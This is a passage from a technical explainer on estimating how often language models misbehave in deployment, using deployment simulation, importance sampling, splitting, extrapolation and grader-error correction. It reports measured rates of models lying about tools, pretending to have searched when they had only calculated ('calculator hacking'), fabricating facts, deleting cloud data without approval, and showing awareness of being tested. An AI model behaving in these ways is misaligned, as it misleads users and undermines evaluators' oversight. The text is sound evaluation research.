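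The number of answers can differ between prompts, as long as the evaluator sets it before seeing any answers. Stopping at the first failure biases the estimate. If the evaluator generates up to 10 answers per prompt, stops when one fails and averages the per-prompt failure shares, the estimate in the example is 2.9 per 10,000 instead of 1.

### Forecasting a new model's rates

Williams and colleagues call their version of this method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

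1. Sample user turns uniformly from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to and including that user message.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and add any to the list of tracked categories.
4. Grade the answers for each category and use the share flagged as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare.

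The study's roughly 1.3 million conversations include about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The 20 categories are 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and unsafe help with self-harm, and nine kinds of misalignment or test awareness, such as lying about tools. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the strongest test because the team fixed them before looking at the production results, although it had revised them after the model's release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

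The study measures error by dividing the larger of the forecast and true rates by the smaller, so forecasts of 5 and 20 are both wrong by a factor of 2 if the true rate is 10. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, reports a median error of 1.5× and says the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. It also says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

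Some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 answers, were:

| Misbehaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

Across 60 pairs of category and model, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some categories are always far more common than others, so a forecast can achieve a high correlation without predicting how rates change between models. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

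The preregistered comparison with the previous model's rates was also a near tie. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed counts. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). They point out that many rates barely changed between the two models. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 categories, compared with 3 of 9 elsewhere. These larger changes matter most to a company deciding whether to release a model, but this subset favours the simulation because it includes only categories where reusing the old rate is wrong by at least 1.5×. Nobody can identify those categories before release.

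The other baseline used adversarial prompts, chosen from production because they had previously caused misbehaviour. A failure rate on such prompts is, by itself, weak evidence about ordinary traffic, so for each category the team fitted a line relating three earlier models' adversarial results to their production rates. The simulation beat this baseline in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but the team doesn't treat the result as confirmatory because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

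The simulation was better than the adversarial prompts at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Of 13 large changes in the rates of disallowed content across three releases, the simulation predicted 12 correctly and the adversarial prompts predicted 7. Three of the adversarial prompts' six misses were for extremism, where they produced no failures in any of the models and so predicted no change. Of all 27 changes, the simulation predicted 20 correctly and the adversarial prompts predicted 16.

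### When the simulated environment is wrong

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in calculator hacking, where the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Reusing GPT-5.2's rate would have been wrong by a factor of about 3.

Sampling noise cannot explain this. In 200,000 answers, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 produces about 3 failures and a rate of 35.2 produces about 70. If the simulated rate really was 1.7, a sample 100 times larger would have given the same wrong forecast, with a relative standard error of about 5%. Variance reduction would not have corrected the forecast either, since it only brings an estimate closer to the simulated rate.

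Regenerating answers with the same model helps to locate such errors. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could compare three rates:

- the original forecast, with GPT-5.4 answering prompts from GPT-5.2's traffic
- a same-model simulation, with GPT-5.4 answering prompts from its own traffic
- the rate in GPT-5.4's real answers

The first two rates share the same model and simulated environment, so they differ because of drift in the prompts. The last two share the same model and traffic, so they differ because of the environment, such as a tool that behaves differently in the simulation. Sampling noise also contributes to both gaps. The overall ratio of forecast to observed rate is the product of the ratios within these two pairs, so errors in opposite directions can cancel and make a poor simulation look accurate.

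With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5×. Prompt drift can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, so the environment must account for at least a factor of 8. The team suspects that the main cause was a difference between the sampling software and the production version, and has since fixed it.

Prompt drift was smaller but is harder to fix through engineering. The team sampled old traffic from a long period and later concluded that the most recent conversations might have worked better. The prefixes also contain the old model's answers, and the method generates only one new turn, so it misses how users would react to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

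An evaluator can't run the same-model check on a new model before release, but can run it on the model's predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does this with GPT-5.5 and reports median errors of 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misalignment. It also plots each error against the spread expected from sampling noise. If a behaviour appears about 20 times in each sample, noise alone makes the two measured rates differ by more than 1.7× about one time in ten. Most of the disallowed-content errors were consistent with noise, but several of the misalignment errors were too large for noise to explain.

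The card then compares the simulated rates of GPT-5.6 Sol, the new model, with those of GPT-5.5. This cancels any environment error that multiplies both models' rates by the same factor, but not one that suppresses a behaviour in only one of them. The card reports no calculator hacking in the simulation, which is weak reassurance given the earlier miss, although the software has changed since then.

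OpenAI says those changes meant its new production measurements were no longer comparable with its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, so it could not check the forecasts fairly. When it published them, OpenAI had warned that drift in traffic and internal processing made them imperfect. An evaluator who wants to check a forecast later should keep a working copy of the whole pipeline that produced it.

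### Simulating tools

The environment is hardest to reproduce when the model acts through tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and letting an untested model repeat them on live systems could cause the harm the evaluator is trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only versions of network services. They then gave a judge model a real continuation and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the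 simulator had all of them. A judge that couldn't tell the two apart would be wrong 50% of the time.

Preparing a prompt of this kind takes more work, because someone has to recover the state of the code. If r is low, generating several answers per prompt could therefore be worthwhile.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 internal Codex tasks by having both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue the same conversations. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, in 34 of Astra's answers and 73 of Sol's. A gap this large is very unlikely to be sampling noise.

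It is less clear whether the rates would hold in real use. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. If this awareness makes a model behave better, the simulated rate will be too low. OpenAI found a similar gap between the models after excluding tasks where either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, but this can't catch awareness that doesn't appear in the reasoning. OpenAI considers the judge test more informative because the original traffic came from a mix of models. In that test, the judge picked Astra's simulated continuation 42.6% of the time.

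Ordinary chat seems easier to simulate. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests, it classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations as tests.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators rarely have access to a company's logs, but they can regenerate answers to public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this for three models, using 100,000 WildChat conversations for each. The average error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for prompts from recent production traffic. Using WildChat to predict which of two models would do better gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

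Some forecast errors were much larger than the average. Sheahan and Carroll tested five models on 19 categories and found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. In the six categories most closely tied to agentic work, meaning long tasks with tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. It contains few prompts that could trigger failures in long tasks with tools, and generating more answers to the same prompts would not add any.

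Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's hidden reasoning either. Withholding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment categories from 2.5× to 3.1× in the three-model test, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll found a much larger effect for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled, as would be expected given that a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

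A public set of prompts allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to flag answers it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with synthetic conversations, and the two methods ranked these models in almost the same order. But a method can rank models correctly and still estimate their rates inaccurately, and the researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models.

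### Sampling prompts unevenly

All of these simulations sampled prompts uniformly. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could use stratified sampling to estimate rarer failures.

The potential gain is much larger than from adjusting k. If a classifier could perfectly identify the 1% of prompts that carry a 1% risk, the evaluator would generate answers only to those prompts and multiply the failure rate by 0.01. A 10% relative standard error would then take about 9,900 answers instead of a million. Real classifiers miss some risky prompts, so the square-root rule and a reserved uniform sample are as useful here as for labelling.

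The uniform sample matters even more for a new model, because the new model may fail on different kinds of prompts than the old one did. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a classifier trained to find dangerous requests would probably not have given high scores to prompts that involve arithmetic. If a new feature leads users to write prompts that the old log doesn't contain, even perfect weighting cannot account for them.

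## Importance sampling and splitting for failures the log hardly contains

If a model fails once in a million answers, a log of a million entries contains about one failure, and regenerating all the answers produces about one more. Importance sampling and splitting both make failures more common in the sample, then weight the results so that the estimate still equals the true rate on average. Importance sampling draws answers from a different model that fails more often. Splitting draws from the deployed model but generates more continuations of unfinished answers that look likely to fail.

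### Weighting answers from another model

Take one prompt, and let P(x) be the probability that the deployed model gives answer x. Let h(x) be 1 if the grader counts x as a failure and 0 otherwise. The chance of failure is the sum of P(x)h(x) over all possible answers. Now let Q(x) be the probability of x under a second model, known as the proposal. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) gives

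sum of P(x)h(x) = sum of Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from the proposal Q, so the evaluator samples answers from Q and averages their scores. Each failure scores its importance weight, w = P(x)/Q(x), and every other answer scores 0. A failure that is 1,000 times as likely under Q as under P therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure.

The estimator is unbiased if Q(x) is above zero for every failing answer the deployed model can give, which is called the coverage condition. Harmless answers don't need coverage because they score 0.

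Suppose the deployed model fails once in 10,000 answers and the proposal fails once in 10, with a weight of 0.001 on every failure. The average score is 0.1 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁴, which matches the deployed model's failure rate. The average squared score is 0.1 × 0.001² = 10⁻⁷, and subtracting the squared mean leaves a variance of 9 × 10⁻⁸. Plain counting has a variance of about 10⁻⁴, so the proposal reduces it about 1,100-fold. A 10% relative standard error therefore takes 900 answers instead of a million.

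An ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the deployed model produces them. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, and a single answer would give that rate exactly, but building the proposal would require already knowing the rate.

To compute a weight, the evaluator multiplies together the two models' probability ratios for every token in the answer, including any hidden reasoning. This requires access to both models' token probabilities, which outside evaluators rarely have. Small differences also accumulate. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the logarithm of the weight for a 400-token answer has a standard deviation of 2. Weights that uneven would reduce the 1,100-fold gain above to about 18-fold.

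### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

Now suppose a tenth of the deployed model's failures are of a kind that the proposal produces only once in 10 million answers. The deployed model produces this kind once in 100,000 answers, so each of these failures has a weight of 100. The other failures still have a weight of 0.001.

With 100,000 answers from this proposal, about 99 runs in 100 contain none of the missing kind. Their estimates are about 10% too low, with a calculated relative standard error of 1%. The remaining run contains one such failure, and its estimate is about 11 times the true rate. The estimator is still unbiased, but its real relative standard error is 100%, three times that of plain counting with the same number of answers. If the proposal could never produce the missing kind, the estimates from all runs would centre on the low figure.

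Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts that explain this result. Dividing the variance per sample by the squared failure rate gives

(1 − r)/r + χ²/r

where r is the proposal's failure rate, and χ² measures how far its mix of failures differs from the deployed model's. Constant weights make χ² zero, so the first example gives 9, compared with about 10,000 for plain counting. In the second example the first term is about 10 and the second is 100,000.

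The evaluator can easily measure r, but χ² depends mostly on failures that the proposal hardly ever produces. As Yang and colleagues point out, a batch can have very even weights while the true χ² is enormous. Checking that the weights of all answers average 1 can reveal a mistake in the token probabilities, but it won't reveal the missing failures, because they change the average by only 1 in 100,000.

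Even a few failures in the deployment log allow a better check. Because Q(x)w² = P(x)w, the average squared score under the proposal equals the failure rate times the average weight of the deployed model's failures. The variance of plain counting is roughly the failure rate, so the average weight of the logged failures is approximately the ratio of importance sampling's variance to that of plain counting. An average weight of 0.001 means that importance sampling reduces the variance a thousandfold, and an average weight of 10 means that it increases the variance tenfold.

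In the second example, this average is about 10, and a random sample of 20 logged failures has an 88% chance of including at least one with a weight of 100. The check needs failures from a random or properly weighted sample of the log, because failures found by a classifier may all be of kinds that the proposal also covers.

### Defensive mixtures

A defensive mixture limits the damage from poor coverage. For each answer, the evaluator uses the deployed model with probability α and the proposal otherwise. The weight becomes

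P(x)/(αP(x) + (1 − α)Q(x))

which can never exceed 1/α. The average squared score is then at most 1/α times that of plain counting, however bad the proposal is. The table applies this to the example with the missing failures, using 100,000 answers in every row.

| Share of answers from the deployed model | Largest possible weight | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 100% |
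| 10% | 10 | 30% |
| 50% | 2 | 14% |
| All (plain counting) | 1 | 32% |

With good coverage, a 50% share of plain samples would only have doubled the variance, which is small compared with the 1,100-fold gain. But the mixture finds the missing failures no faster than its plain samples do. Even with a 50% share, six runs in ten contain none of these failures, and the error calculated from those runs is still too small.

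The mixing has to apply to whole answers. Angell and colleagues instead mix the two models' probabilities at every token, which limits each token's ratio to 1/α. For a 100-token answer, the limit is then (1/α)¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ when α is one half. Token-level mixing guarantees coverage and usually brings the proposal closer to the deployed model, but that limit is far too high to protect against very large ratios.

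In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) estimate how often models get variations of school maths problems wrong. They learn which numbers and words in a template tend to cause errors, sample those more often, and mix in uniform sampling to keep the weights bounded. The uniform sample of prompts recommended earlier works in the same way. In one template, a single value accounted for 81% of the errors made by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the method needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling. Failures in real traffic may be less concentrated, and no template lists every prompt that users could write.

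### Results with less safe versions of a model

Angell and colleagues choose their proposal from several less safe versions of the model under test. The versions differ in how far they depart from the original and in how many tokens they write before the original takes over. After that, every token's importance ratio is 1, so the weights spread no further. The researchers use a small labelled trial on 10% of the requests to select a single proposal for all of them.

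The main test uses the 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark on five models of up to about 14 billion parameters. With 1,000 answers per request, the estimates mostly agree with plain counts from 10,000 answers. A second test measures sycophancy and made-up facts in two models, using 20 leading but harmless questions for each trait. Importance sampling is at least as accurate as plain counting at every sample size, and its advantage is largest for the rarer trait, sycophancy. The 10 to 20-fold saving in samples mentioned earlier comes from these tests. The paper also reports estimating probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

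For rare failures, the plain counts are a noisy reference and are also biased upwards, because the comparison excludes requests whose 10,000 answers contained no failure. A request with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 is excluded 37% of the time. When it is included, its count averages about 1.6 in 10,000, so an exact estimate would look too low. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, any included count is at least ten times the true rate.

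Rewording a request can also change its failure rate greatly. For one request, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 when researchers used the riskiest of 25 ordinary paraphrases. The first figure is too small to confirm by counting harmful answers directly, but counts on the riskiest paraphrases agreed with the estimates. An evaluator who measures a dozen hand-written prompts very precisely may therefore learn little about the rate in real traffic.

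### From one prompt to a deployment log

To estimate the failure rate for a whole log, the evaluator draws prompts at random, estimates each prompt's chance of failure by importance sampling, and averages the estimates. The average is unbiased because each estimate is unbiased. If some prompts were more likely to be drawn than others, the evaluator also applies Horvitz–Thompson weights.

A better proposal reduces only the noise from sampling the model's answers, not the noise from sampling prompts. In the earlier example, where 1% of prompts have a 1% chance of failure, suppose a proposal fails half the time on the risky prompts and every failure has the same weight. With one answer per prompt, it needs about 19,900 prompts to reach a 10% relative standard error, while plain counting needs a million answers. Even a perfect proposal would need 9,900 prompts for the same precision, as conditional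 Monte Carlo does.

Angell and colleagues leave this step to future work. They chose prompts with a noticeable chance of failure so they could check their results, and they note that the chance is negligible for a typical harmless prompt. The 10- to 20-fold saving is therefore per risky prompt, and the saving for a log could be larger or smaller. For conversations with several turns, they suggest simulating the user's replies. The probabilities of those replies cancel out of the weights, but simulated users may not behave like real ones.

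An evaluator who has both models can also apply the potential estimator (see the section on filtered Monte Carlo) to the weighted answers to remove some of the noise that importance sampling leaves.

### When training a proposal costs more than it saves

Choosing a proposal with a labelled trial requires some examples of the failure, which is a problem if it happens once in a billion answers. Iterative Unalignment, introduced by Yang and colleagues, trains a copy of the model without any such examples. It uses a smoother signal that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely, and penalises the copy for moving too far from the original. It adjusts the penalty according to how uneven the observed importance weights are.

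The researchers tested it on 319 events with two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. The table shows one group of events, in which GPT-2 had to produce three given words in order within 10 tokens. It compares the number of samples needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true rate.

| Rate of the event | Samples with plain counting | Samples with Iterative Unalignment | Saving in samples | Saving in compute |
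|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 12× | 0.0169× |
| 1.0 in 10,000 | 28,999 | 256 | 113× | 0.423× |
| 3.0 in 100,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 388× | 1.44× |
| 5.8 in a million | 521,040 | 512 | 1,020× | 7.55× |
| 1.3 in a million | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 2,090× | 35.3× |

For the most common event, the method needed one-twelfth as many samples as plain counting but about 59 times as much compute, including training. Training takes a fixed amount of compute, so it matters less as plain counting requires more. The two methods used equal compute at an event rate somewhere between 3 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. For single words with rates between one in a billion and one in 10 million, the method reduced compute by a median factor of 5,670.

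These savings are for estimates within a factor of ten, a much looser target than a 10% relative standard error. Each proposal was also specific to one event, and the method holds the prompt fixed. Training a new proposal for each of thousands of logged prompts would take far too much compute, so estimating from a log would require one proposal that works across many prompts.

For the single-word events, Yang and colleagues use the same calculation as SCOPE to get reliable reference values. For the rarest of these events in 50-token texts from GPT-2, the references have a relative standard error of about 0.7%. If a single token defines the failure, an evaluator should use SCOPE directly and skip the training. Iterative Unalignment is meant for failures without such a shortcut, but its accuracy is also hardest to verify for those failures.

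### Splitting unfinished answers

Splitting needs no second model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapt a version of it from physical simulation:

1. Start N answers to the same prompt, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the model extend every answer by a few tokens, then sort the unfinished answers into groups according to how dangerous they look.
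3. Give each group a number of places. Fill them by drawing from the group's answers in proportion to their weights, and divide the group's total weight equally among the copies.
4. Repeat until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of those that failed.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers look likelier to end in failure, and that each has a 1% chance of doing so while the rest have no chance. Without splitting, the 10 would produce 0.1 failures on average. If splitting gives each group 500 of the 1,000 places, the riskier group's total weight of 0.01 is divided among 500 copies, so each copy has a weight of 0.00002. About five of these copies fail, which gives an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The relative standard error is about 56%, compared with 316% for plain counting with 1,000 answers.

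The estimate is unbiased however the answers are grouped, because redrawing preserves each answer's weight on average. But poor grouping makes the estimate noisier. If the failures in this example came from the other group, that group would have about half as many answers, each with about twice the weight, and the variance would roughly double.

In experiments with a small story-writing model, the choice of grouping determined whether the method beat plain counting. Liu and colleagues estimated how often the model continued one prompt with a toxic story, which happened about once in 80,000 attempts. Random groups gave a gain over plain counting of 0.18×, so the method needed more than five times as many samples. Grouping by the toxicity score of the unfinished text gave 0.38×, probably because the ending is hard to predict from early text. The best design grouped by the model's internal activations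 at first and later by the toxicity score, for a gain of 2.16×.

The paper also reports smaller errors than Angell and colleagues' method, but the evidence is weak. The reference value for the toxic stories comes from only 13 failures. On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the splitting estimates were closer to the reference in all three categories shown. But these failures occurred at rates between 0.25% and 3.8%, and in the two more common categories, plain counting with the same 1,024 answers would have had about the same spread or less.

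Splitting has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made failures about 6.6 times as common, and re-estimated the rate from the same stories. The splitting estimates were within about 14% of the new reference value. The importance sampling estimate was 58% too low because its proposal distribution targeted the old definition and seldom produced the stories that only the new definition counts as failures.

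If a score tracks progress towards failure, an evaluator can also split by score levels. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes this method, which writes a rare probability as the product of the conditional probabilities of reaching each level from the one before. A one-in-a-million event might become six steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance. In the ideal case, 1,000 samples per step give a relative standard error of about 23%, while plain counting would need about 18.5 million samples for the same error. Scores for harmful answers rarely rise this smoothly.

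### Extrapolating from common failures

Extrapolation estimates a rare failure rate by fitting a curve to rates measured under conditions where failures are common, then extending it to conditions where they are rare. It can take much less compute than the other methods, but it does not give an unbiased estimate. If the curve has the wrong shape, collecting more samples will not remove the resulting error.

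Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, call their version Logit Path Extrapolation. They blend a model with a less safe variant in varying proportions and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. Below a compliance rate of 50%, the logarithm of the rate falls roughly in a straight line as the share of the original model rises. Extending the line to a 100% share gives the estimate for the original model. The straight line is an empirical finding, and the researchers warn that it may not hold in other settings. If the rate falls by a factor of 10,000 along the line and the fitted slope is 10% too shallow, the estimate is 2.5 times too high.

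The saving of up to 30-fold was measured on a ranking task. The task was to take requests that Qwen 3 4B refused 100 times in a row and identify those it would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. A method that overstated every rate tenfold would do just as well on this test. The method tested also beat importance sampling, but in that comparison the importance sampler drew directly from the less safe variant, without tuning the proposal.

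A reader's comment on the post describes how the method can fail. Suppose a model calls the user a numbskull once in a million answers and a buffoon once in 100,000. The less safe variant often says "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon". In the blends, only "numbskull" becomes more common, so the extrapolated rate is one in a million, which is 11 times too low. Importance sampling would usually miss "buffoon" too, but an occasional huge weight would correct the average, whereas extrapolation has no such correction.

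Other forecasts extrapolate across prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) finds that the risk of the most dangerous queries in a sample follows a power law in the number of queries. If the highest chance of failure grew tenfold with every tenfold increase in queries, a highest chance of one in a million among 1,000 queries would suggest one of about 1 in 1,000 among a million queries. The paper reports useful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as it tested. These forecasts help a company judge whether any user will meet a failure, but they don't give the average rate over all traffic, which also depends on how many prompts have smaller risks.

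A third kind of extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal scores and estimates the failure rate from the distribution's tail. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) found that this method beat plain sampling, but importance sampling tended to do better.

### Is Amplify, Locate, Estimate unbiased?

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) extrapolate from a single labelled batch. They use a family of models in which one setting controls how common failures are, and choose a value where failures are frequent enough to count. Choosing this value requires extra answers but no labels. They then label 1,024 new answers at that value.

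The share of failures in the batch gives one point on the curve, and the same failures are used to estimate the slope. Each model in the family assigns a probability to every answer, so the evaluator can calculate how fast the logarithm of a failing answer's probability changes with the setting. The average of these rates of change over the failures estimates the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate. Extending a straight line with that slope from the known point gives the reported rate.

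This headline estimate is biased. It assumes that the line stays straight up to the target model, and even if it does, noise in the slope raises the average estimate because the final step takes an exponential. The procedure sometimes reports no extrapolated rate, for example when the batch has fewer than two failures. As a cross-check, Reichherzer and colleagues also compute an importance sampling estimate from the same batch, which is unbiased if the amplified model can produce every failure the target can and the evaluator doesn't discard batches after seeing the labels.

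The method estimated 41 failure rates for versions of Qwen3-8B that sometimes write insecure code, and 37 of the extrapolated rates were within a factor of three of direct counts, including some near 1 in 100,000. Some of those counts include only five failures, so they are also uncertain. With the same number of labels, the single-batch slope had a median error of 1.35×, compared with 2.11× for a line fitted to four batches, as in Logit Path Extrapolation.

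For longer pieces of code, the better estimate depended on coverage. The researchers measured it as the share of directly observed failures whose exact program also appeared among the amplified model's failures. Five of the 12 results were:

| Coverage | Directly counted rate | Extrapolated rate ÷ counted rate | Importance sampling rate ÷ counted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 in 10,000 | 1.31 | 0.013 |
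| 12% | 8 in 100,000 | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 3.9 in 1,000 | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 94% | 9 in 100,000 | 1.86 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 2.9 in 100 | 1.16 | 1.02 |

In the first row, the unbiased method's estimate was about 77 times too low. Its 95% interval ran from 0.8% to 2% of the counted rate, so an evaluator could not have detected the error from the interval. In a separate test with stronger amplification, one estimate was 283 times too low because the batch was missing one answer that had supplied 99.1% of the estimate at a slightly weaker setting.

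A large gap between the two estimates is a reason to distrust both, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both estimates use the same failures. In the insult example, both would usually come out near one in a million. Plain samples from the deployed model would eventually include the second insult, but a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would take about 300,000 samples.

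## Correcting for grader mistakes

An unbiased sampling method gives, on average, the correct rate of outputs the grader flags. If the grader makes mistakes, that rate can differ from the rate of harmful outputs, by more than tenfold when failures are rare.

A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs it flags. Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's outputs is harmful, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In a million outputs, the grader flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The apparent rate is then 10.9 per 10,000, about 11 times the true rate, and only about one flag in 12 is correct.

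The usual error calculation doesn't reflect this. With 1,090 flags, the relative standard error is 3%, and the 95% interval runs from about 10.3 to 11.5 per 10,000. The same problem distorts comparisons between models. If a new model halves the true rate, the apparent rate falls by only 4%.

False positives distort the estimate more than missed violations do because nearly every output is harmless. Dobi and colleagues show that for rare violations the relative bias is roughly the false-positive rate divided by the true rate, minus the share of violations missed. Missed violations can therefore lower an estimate by at most 100%, but false positives can raise it by much more. If the true rate were one in a million, a grader with a 0.1% false-positive rate would overstate it about a thousandfold.

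### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An evaluator who knows both error rates can work backwards from the apparent rate. Flags come either from harmful outputs or from harmless ones, so

apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

apparent rate − false-positive rate = true rate × (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

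and dividing gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from a 1978 paper on disease screening:

true rate = (apparent rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (0.0010899 − 0.001) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.0001, which is the true rate of 1 in 10,000. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same formula to language-model graders.

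The numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the false-positive rate changes the corrected rate a lot. If the evaluator assumes a false-positive rate of 0.09% when it is really 0.1%, the corrected rate is 2.1 per 10,000, more than double the true rate. If they assume 0.11%, the corrected rate is negative. Errors in sensitivity matter much less, since assuming 80% when it is really 90% raises the corrected rate by only about 13%.

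Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking the formula's denominator, Youden's J, before trusting a correction, because the estimate becomes unstable as J approaches zero. This check is sensible for common failures, but a high J doesn't mean the correction is reliable for rare ones. In the example, J is 0.899, close to its maximum of 1, and the correction is still extremely fragile.

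### How many validation cases it takes

Evaluators estimate the grader's error rates from a validation set of outputs that both experts and the grader have labelled. With n harmless outputs in the set, the standard error of the corrected rate is at least about √(false-positive rate ÷ n) ÷ sensitivity. To reduce the standard error to 10% of the true rate in the example, the evaluator needs about 12 million verified harmless outputs. Experts could reach the same precision without a grader by labelling a random sample of a million outputs.

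In general, a separate validation set saves labels only if the false-positive rate is below roughly the true rate times the square of the sensitivity. Here that threshold is 0.8 per 10,000, and the grader's false-positive rate is 12 times higher.

A more realistic validation set might hold 10,000 random outputs, with about 10 false positives and one real failure, so it would provide almost no information about sensitivity. Even if the evaluator knew the sensitivity from elsewhere, the corrected rate would have a standard error of 3.5 per 10,000 and would be negative about 40% of the time. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) lists frequent negative estimates as one of the method's two main problems. The other is that it treats the error rates as known.

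Replacing negative values with zero causes a new bias, because it removes the low errors and keeps the high ones. In this example it would raise the average estimate to about 2 per 10,000. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) also found an upward bias in simulations where infections were rare and the test often gave false positives, and attributed most of it to this truncation. The apparent rate below which the estimate becomes zero can be high. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers as similar or not. The model wrongly classified 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs in the validation set as similar, so the correction turned any apparent rate below 3.2% into zero.

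Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, address the narrower question of whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit. They convert the limit into a limit on the flagged rate, then lower it to allow for uncertainty in both of the grader's error rates. This controls the risk of approving an unsafe model. In their main comparison, with a limit of 25% and only 100 human labels, the method can beat using the human labels alone if the grader is good enough. For rare failures, the allowance for uncertainty is larger than the limit. With 10,000 harmless validation cases and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, even a model that never fails would usually not pass the test for a limit below about 6 per 10,000.

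The problem is smaller if the grader makes almost no false positives, but the evaluator has to show this. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 1 in 100,000, they need about 300,000 verified harmless cases without a single error, since a rate that high would produce at least one error 95% of the time. At 1 in 100,000, false positives would still inflate the estimate of a true rate of 1 in 10,000 by 10%. If the evaluator checks only 3,000 cases and finds no errors, they can conclude only that the false-positive rate is below 1 in 1,000, the rate that caused the elevenfold error.

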